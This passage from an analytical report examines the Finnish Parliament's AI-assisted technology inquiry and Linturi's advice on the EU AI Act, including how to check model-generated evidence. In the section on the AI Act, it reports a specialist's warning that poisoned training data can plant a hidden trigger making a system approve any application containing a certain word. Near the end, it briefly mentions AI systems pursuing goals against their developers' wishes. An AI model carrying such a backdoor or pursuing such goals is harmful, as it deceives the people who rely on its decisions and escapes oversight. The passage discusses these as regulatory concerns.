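Björkroth and colleagues again had two goals: to get an up-to-date picture of the technologies most likely to change society by 2045, and to see how far AI could support a complete inquiry "under explicit analytical constraints". The AI worked with fixed reference texts at each stage. These defined the technologies for which it gathered evidence, the twenty functions of society, and the criteria for scoring maturity and impact.

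The 90-page summary presents the results twice, once by the twenty functions of society and once by the hundred technologies. It sorts the technologies into twelve groups, two more than in 2018, so readers can see patterns among related ones.

Most of the research is in the appendices, which run to over 2,000 pages. They contain a table of all the expected effects, a detailed entry for each technology with its maturity and sources, an account of the effects arranged by function, the reference texts, and the scoring criteria. Björkroth and colleagues designed this material mainly for AI systems to read. They gave it a standard structure so that a model can find related passages without reading everything, and published it as a data package with instructions for building a chatbot.

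As an example, Linturi built a customised version of ChatGPT that can be shared by link. Anyone with a free account can question it about the results. When the report came out, the free version was enough for exploring it, but deeper answers required a longer "extended thinking" mode. Readers who prefer another company's model can load the same package of data and instructions into it, though Björkroth and colleagues warn that the quality of the answers still differs between models.

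AI's role in this work is very different from the one Linturi proposed in 2021, which was to help members prepare for a conversation with experts. In 2026 AI gathered much of the evidence and helped to assess it, and it now answers members' questions about the result.

### What a legislature gains and risks

The gain in speed is valuable because eight years passed between the last two full rounds, too long for a method that relies on reassessment. The pilot took about half a year to examine one technology, and about a year after publishing the pilot, the team had a hundred ready. If the next round takes months, the committee could update the list in every electoral term, or even every year.

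Somebody still has to check what the models produce. At ten minutes for each of the 2,000 pairs, one person would need about 330 hours, or nine working weeks. Checking a random sample would be more practical. If a checker examined 100 statements and found no errors, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of all the statements were wrong. That would still allow for almost 60 mistakes, but a committee would know roughly how far to trust the full set. The checker would have to open the sources, because a genuine reference may not support the sentence that cites it.

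Tracing a conclusion back to its evidence is harder than it was in 2018. An answer from the chatbot is a model's summary of an appendix that AI helped to write, and the appendix summarises material that AI helped to find. Errors can enter at every stage. A reader who takes the trouble can work backwards using the source references and the standard structure of the appendices.

The pilot shows how easily readers can lose track of the evidence behind a claim. Its summary for policymakers introduces many points with phrases such as "potential future impacts suggest". Björkroth and colleagues define weak signals as "potential future impacts", and in this project those were mostly statements generated by a model. The summary warns, for instance, that robots could reduce people's earnings from work, but a member reading it can't see which statements the warning is based on, or whether anything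 else supports it. The detail is in the chapters on each function, which few busy members are likely to read.

Outsiders have the same difficulty. *Taustaraportti Teknologian tulevaisuuskuvat 2050* (2026), a background report by Sitra, Finland's public innovation fund, cites the pilot when describing how new sensors and algorithms are making robots versatile and safe in changing surroundings. The passage may well draw on the part that the human analyst wrote, but readers cannot tell, because the citation gives only the committee's name, a number and the year. AI-assisted work thus gets the same standing as any other parliamentary publication.

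Using AI has also reduced human participation in the RTI. Expert workshops helped identify effects in 2018, but the pilot used AI for this stage, which took the most work. A model can list the objections that nurses or lorry drivers might have to a robot, and the list may include some that a workshop would miss. But a parliament has reasons to ask people about changes to their own lives even if the list is already complete.

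The dependence on a commercial service is easier to manage, because the data package works with other models. Linturi's chatbot is more dependent because it requires a ChatGPT login. Björkroth and colleagues chose the platform because sharing such chatbots was free "at least in spring 2026". OpenAI could change the price, withdraw the feature or replace the underlying model, which might change the chatbot's answers. Two members on opposite sides of a debate could already get different answers from the same data by using different models.

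In 2021, Linturi attached the full transcripts so that anyone could check what had led to each answer, and the pilot team kept its prompts for the same reason. A member who consults the chatbot alone leaves no public record. If the committee uses an answer in its work, it could publish the question, the date and the model, and cite the appendix entry and original source instead of the chatbot.

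## What has Linturi advised Parliament to do about AI?

In 2021 and 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Linturi advised Parliament on AI in several statements. He wanted Finland to adopt useful applications early and EU law not to hinder people who use AI for their own purposes. He also proposed that every citizen have support intelligence (*tukiäly*), his term for AI that a person directs to aid their own abilities.

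### The forecasts behind the advice

The committee's 2013 technology report did not use the term AI, as the committee notes in its foreword to *Tekoälyratkaisut tänään ja tulevaisuudessa* (Ailisto, Myllymäki and colleagues, 2022), a book on AI that it commissioned from Finnish experts. By 2018, many of the leading entries used AI or supplied it with data.

In late 2026, four of the 2018 entries stand as follows:

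- **Neural networks and deep learning (first)** are the basis of today's chatbots, image generators and AI agents, so the ranking looks right so far.
- **Driverless vehicles (second)** carry paying passengers in a number of American and Chinese cities, but people still do nearly all of the world's driving.
- **Work done by AI services from anywhere in the world (fourth)** has become common in programming and customer service. Most jobs still need people.
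- **Speech recognition, speech synthesis and interpreting (eighth)** are now ordinary functions of a phone.

This is a good record after eight years. Putting deep learning first was not risky, since it was already attracting heavy investment in 2018, but the fourth entry was a bolder choice.

In his April 2021 statement on the GPT-3 hearing, Linturi noted that applications using GPT-3 were producing nearly 5 billion words a day, which he equated to about 100 million newspaper articles a month. If later models helped to produce 10 billion articles a day by the late 2020s, some 3,000 times as many, he thought mass media would be dead. So would social media, because most of the participants would be virtual. People would get their information from their own AI and from other people in person. The legal system would also be in trouble, because AI could write an appeal against any official decision,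 citing every relevant directive, law and precedent, and nobody would have time to read them all.

Newspapers, broadcasters and social networks are still operating in late 2026. The decade isn't over, but the forecast about the media doesn't account for readers' ability to ignore much of what is published. An abundance of easily produced text might make a trusted newspaper more valuable. The forecast about appeals is stronger, since an authority has to deal with each appeal it receives, and until now the effort of writing one has kept the numbers down. Appeals are also the problem a parliament can do most about, for instance through fees, length limits or software that helps officials sort them. Fees and limits would also deter some people with valid complaints.

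### The statement on the AI Act

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, a law that sorts uses of AI by risk. It would ban some uses, set strict requirements for high-risk ones and impose few or no requirements on the rest. Linturi responded in June with *Tekoälyn kansalais-/tukiälynäkökulman huomiointi tekoälyn sääntelyssä* (Linturi, 2021), a statement to Parliament. He considered the proposal justified and supported the risk classes, but he saw many problems with where the Commission had set the boundaries between them.

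His most general objection was that such rules also block systems that nobody has developed yet. This loss takes imagination to foresee, and legislators often notice it only after competitors elsewhere have shown the benefits, found other ways to limit the harms and taken the market. The loss is real, but legislators are just as ignorant of harms that nobody has imagined, so the argument doesn't favour fewer rules by itself. Linturi was well placed to show what would be lost, since the 2018 report had listed more than 300 applications of AI. He mentions that list but relies on a handful of examples instead of checking the draft against it.

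He also argued that it is easier to regulate what an AI system does than what it has stored. A system that learns by watching and listening may have hundreds of billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and nobody can tell which observations have left a trace in them. To keep out everything that data protection law forbids, developers would have to make the system blind and deaf. The system's explanations don't help much either. Linturi compared them to those of people who, when pressed, come up with a reason that sounds rational but may not be why they acted. He concluded that authorities should supervise AI much as they supervise people.

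Other experts gave the committee reasons to doubt that this is enough. *Valiokunnan lausunto TuVL 9/2021 vp* (2021), the Committee for the Future's statement on the proposal, reports a security specialist's warning about hidden triggers. Someone who tampers with the training data could, for example, make a system approve every application that contains a certain harmless-looking word. Such a trigger is practically impossible to find in the finished system, so the specialist wanted checks on how developers build these systems. Sensitive training data can also leak out of a finished system. Linturi's point about parameters still holds, but a regulator who looked only at behaviour would miss both problems.

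The objection Linturi cared about most was that the Commission had treated organisations as the users of AI and citizens as consumers who need protection. He thought it had overlooked people who use AI to gain abilities that more talented people have naturally. He asked it to keep the rules light for people with impaired sight, hearing or memory, because heavy procedures could make their aids too expensive. He wanted devices to be free to recognise their authorised users and to help disabled people recognise those around them. Driverless cars also have to classify people, to predict when a child might run into the road.

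### Manipulation and deepfakes

The draft banned subliminal manipulation that could cause material, physical or psychological harm. Linturi, who has taught manipulation and lobbying, thought the ban was far too vague, because people constantly influence one another subconsciously in sales, politics and dating. For example, if someone asked an AI to motivate them to climb mountains and then had an accident, it would be unclear whether the AI's praise of climbing was harmful manipulation. On a broad reading, the ban could even have covered the committee's role-playing with GPT-3. Linturi asked for narrow definitions and a list of things the ban did not cover. He also wanted an exemption for general-purpose AI if the user clearly knows that what it says may be manipulative, or has chosen the character of the conversation.

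Linturi's exemption would cover both the climber, who knows what they are asking for, and a desperate person who sets up an adviser to agree with everything and may not notice their judgement changing over weeks of conversation. The ban should protect people like the second.

The final Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, meets part of his request. Article 5 bans a technique only if its aim or effect is to distort someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The preamble adds that ordinary, lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation. But the ban now also covers deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques that are not subliminal, and it does not exempt AI whose character the user has chosen.

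The draft also required people to disclose deepfakes, meaning AI-made or altered images, sound or video that seem authentic. Linturi was already giving some presentations through a "talking head", an animated likeness that looks steadily into the camera while he reads his speech from paper. He didn't want to label all of these presentations. He thought people should be free to correct their gaze or look more alert on video without telling the other party, and that such help should be as private as a prosthesis.

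The comparison is convincing for someone with a speech impediment but weaker for the talking head, because viewers judge a speaker's sincerity by eye contact, which here the software generates. Linturi himself later made a good argument for labels when he warned the World Summit of the Committees of the Future that "we can no longer rely on what we see" in his speech *Introduction and remarks on the AI demonstration* (Linturi, 2022).

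Article 50 of the final Act keeps the duty to disclose deepfakes but exempts users in purely personal, non-professional activity. Someone who corrects their gaze in a family video call does not have to disclose it, but Linturi's professional presentations would probably need a label. Recognition systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be are outside the high-risk class, but glasses that tell a blind person who is approaching could still fall within it.

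An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). This gives the makers of such aids more time to comply but does not exempt them.

### How far did Parliament follow him?

The Committee for the Future repeated most of Linturi's detailed requests in its statement, including the exemption for user-defined AI and the comparison with a prosthesis. But it presented them as the views of "an expert" and didn't endorse them there. In its formal opinion, according to the Swedish version, *Utlåtande FrUU 9/2021 rd* (2021), the committee supported the government's position with special emphasis on certain points.

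The committee summarised its main positions in its foreword to Ailisto and colleagues. It proposed that the EU should put support intelligence at the centre of its AI policy, so that citizens would be active users of AI. It also wanted to protect small languages, and it objected to precautionary rules that would hinder technology that helps deaf people to hear or blind people to see. As a warning it cited gene technology, where authorities in the 2010s had to apply definitions written in the early 1990s, before gene editing existed, to gene editing. The committee adopted Linturi's vision but left out his legal drafting, including the manipulation exemption and the right to unlabelled corrections.

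The Grand Committee, which handles EU legislation on behalf of Parliament, also heard Linturi. In *Valiokunnan lausunto SuVL 3/2021 vp* (2021), the committee warned that reading the high-risk class too broadly could unintentionally keep services for special groups, such as support intelligence, off the market. The statement's sentence on people's right to influence and benefit from the use of their data is almost identical to one in the Committee for the Future's summary. But the Grand Committee also welcomed the duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and it formally decided only to join the government's position.

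That position called for clear and proportionate definitions of the banned uses before Linturi commented on it. The changes he wanted in Article 5 therefore can't count as evidence of his influence, especially as many governments and companies took part in the negotiations. Two parliamentary committees used his concept, which is a clearer achievement.

### An AI adviser for every citizen

Linturi explained support intelligence most fully in a chapter for Ailisto and colleagues, where he described two futures. In the first, which he called AI guided by Big Brother, companies and regulators decide on the personality, aims and values of conversational AI. They can try to make it safe, but people disagree about whose values it should have, and it may be unable to discuss difficult subjects. In the second, which he called the "little siblings'" support intelligence, users describe the adviser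 they want. For example, they could ask it to speak as a person with a drug addiction to learn how such a person thinks, as readers do with characters in novels. The danger is that users may wish to harm others, or may not realise that what they want is bad for them.

Linturi preferred the second future because free societies have traditionally trusted people in this way. He had also seen how easily a company could withdraw access when OpenAI, after the committee's trial, stopped allowing services that gave the public uncensored access to GPT-3 in any role they chose.

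In May 2022, Linturi proposed that the World Summit discuss a public support intelligence service, modelled on libraries and public broadcasting. Contributors would assemble the training material from the world's literature, art and science in a joint project like Wikipedia, and states would pay for the computing. In the book he had asked Finland to promote support intelligence as a right throughout the EU. Everyone would have access, in their own language, to an AI that they could personalise and that was at least as good as GPT-3. He put the cost at a fraction of public broadcasting budgets.

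He gave no calculation for that estimate, and the cost of keeping the service up to date would probably have been the larger problem. A service at GPT-3's level would have looked outdated within a year, and few people would use it if a free commercial chatbot were much better. Such chatbots have since weakened the argument about access. The argument about values is still good, because a company can change its model's rules whenever it likes. But a government that pays for the computing could also press for its own rules, so the service would need legal protection like that of public broadcasters.

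Linturi's recommendations of April 2021 were more modest. He advised Finland to adopt the benefits of AI already within reach as fast as possible, and to keep studying AI through practical trials, since it had been discussed in general and academic terms for decades. He also wanted Finland to work with the other Nordic countries, and perhaps the EU, to make global systems usable in Finnish and Swedish. He did not think a separate Finnish model was realistic, because GPT-3's training data exceeded everything available in written Finnish. He expected large models to learn from international material, with small languages then connected to what the models had learned. The leading commercial models now work in Finnish, which supports his reasoning.

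At the World Summit in October 2022, Linturi demonstrated what he meant by user control. He had GPT-3 write a speech for "Earth Mother, Gaia" from a description of her and her audience and a short outline. He cut repetition from the text but added no words of his own. An image generator illustrated the speech, and another program supplied a talking head to deliver it. Linturi then told the delegates that this decade would determine whether people use AI according to their own values or those of companies or governments. He wanted users to be able to see what information an AI had learned from and what motivation it was following.

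Users can currently give a commercial chatbot a role and a style, but the company sets the limits, and laws such as the AI Act restrict the company. Legislators have to work out which decisions belong to users, companies and the law. Linturi's answer in the book was to restrict mass manipulation and mass surveillance but leave individual use alone. That works for propaganda, which needs large numbers of messages or accounts, but not for harm that one person can cause with one conversation, such as by getting help with a serious crime.

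### The dangers, and when to act on them

Linturi sees dangers as well as promise in AI. He wrote in the book that even the language models of the time could manipulate people on a scale dangerous to society. He thought the remedy had to be either transparency about an AI's goals or public control of what it says. He went much further in his 2022 topic proposals, pointing out that relatively few people control the technology on which everyone's prosperity depends, while much of humanity is easy to mislead. He compared virtual worlds controlled by single companies to feudal estates, where only the lord's word counts. He asked how democracies would cope when AI and automated armies support totalitarian governments, and what role would be left for most people if the wealthy needed only machines and a few workers.

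The gravest danger on Linturi's list is the collapse of civilisation. He introduced it through the Fermi paradox, which asks why we see no sign of other intelligent life in a universe with so many planets. One proposed answer is that technology lets ever smaller groups cause ever greater destruction, so no advanced civilisation lasts long. He wanted researchers to examine the credible scenarios and find a way to avoid them. He also described a future of cheap solar power, longer lives and land returned to nature, and thought a mixture of that future and collapse was perhaps most likely.

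In all these cases, people use AI to cause harm. Linturi does not list the risk that AI systems will pursue goals against their developers' wishes, which many researchers now consider major, so a parliament that relied on his statements alone would have missed it.

Linturi's advice on when to act is also hard to reconcile with his worst scenarios. In April 2021 he wrote that taking risks into account is important but can happen only as understanding grows. The GPT-3 hearing is a good example, because members could see the invented facts for themselves and nobody got hurt. This approach suits harms that are small, visible and easy to stop, but with automated armies or the collapse of civilisation, a society may get no chance to correct its mistake.

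Even with lesser harms, waiting to legislate leaves people unprotected. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act also banned apps that use AI to make fake nude images of people. Such apps had existed since 2019, and the harm to the victims was obvious from the start. This is the kind of narrow ban that Linturi had asked for, and it threatens none of the uses he wanted to protect. Legislators could have passed it years earlier without settling the harder questions about manipulation.

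Trials offer a middle course if they are small, can be stopped, take place before a system is in general use, and have someone to learn from them. The committee called a culture of experimentation "the best we can do" in its 2018 statement on AI, which it quotes in the foreword to Ailisto and colleagues. But it added that experiments need systematic ethical reflection and a system that turns the experience into understanding and legislation. Linturi recommended the trials but did not say who should run such a system.
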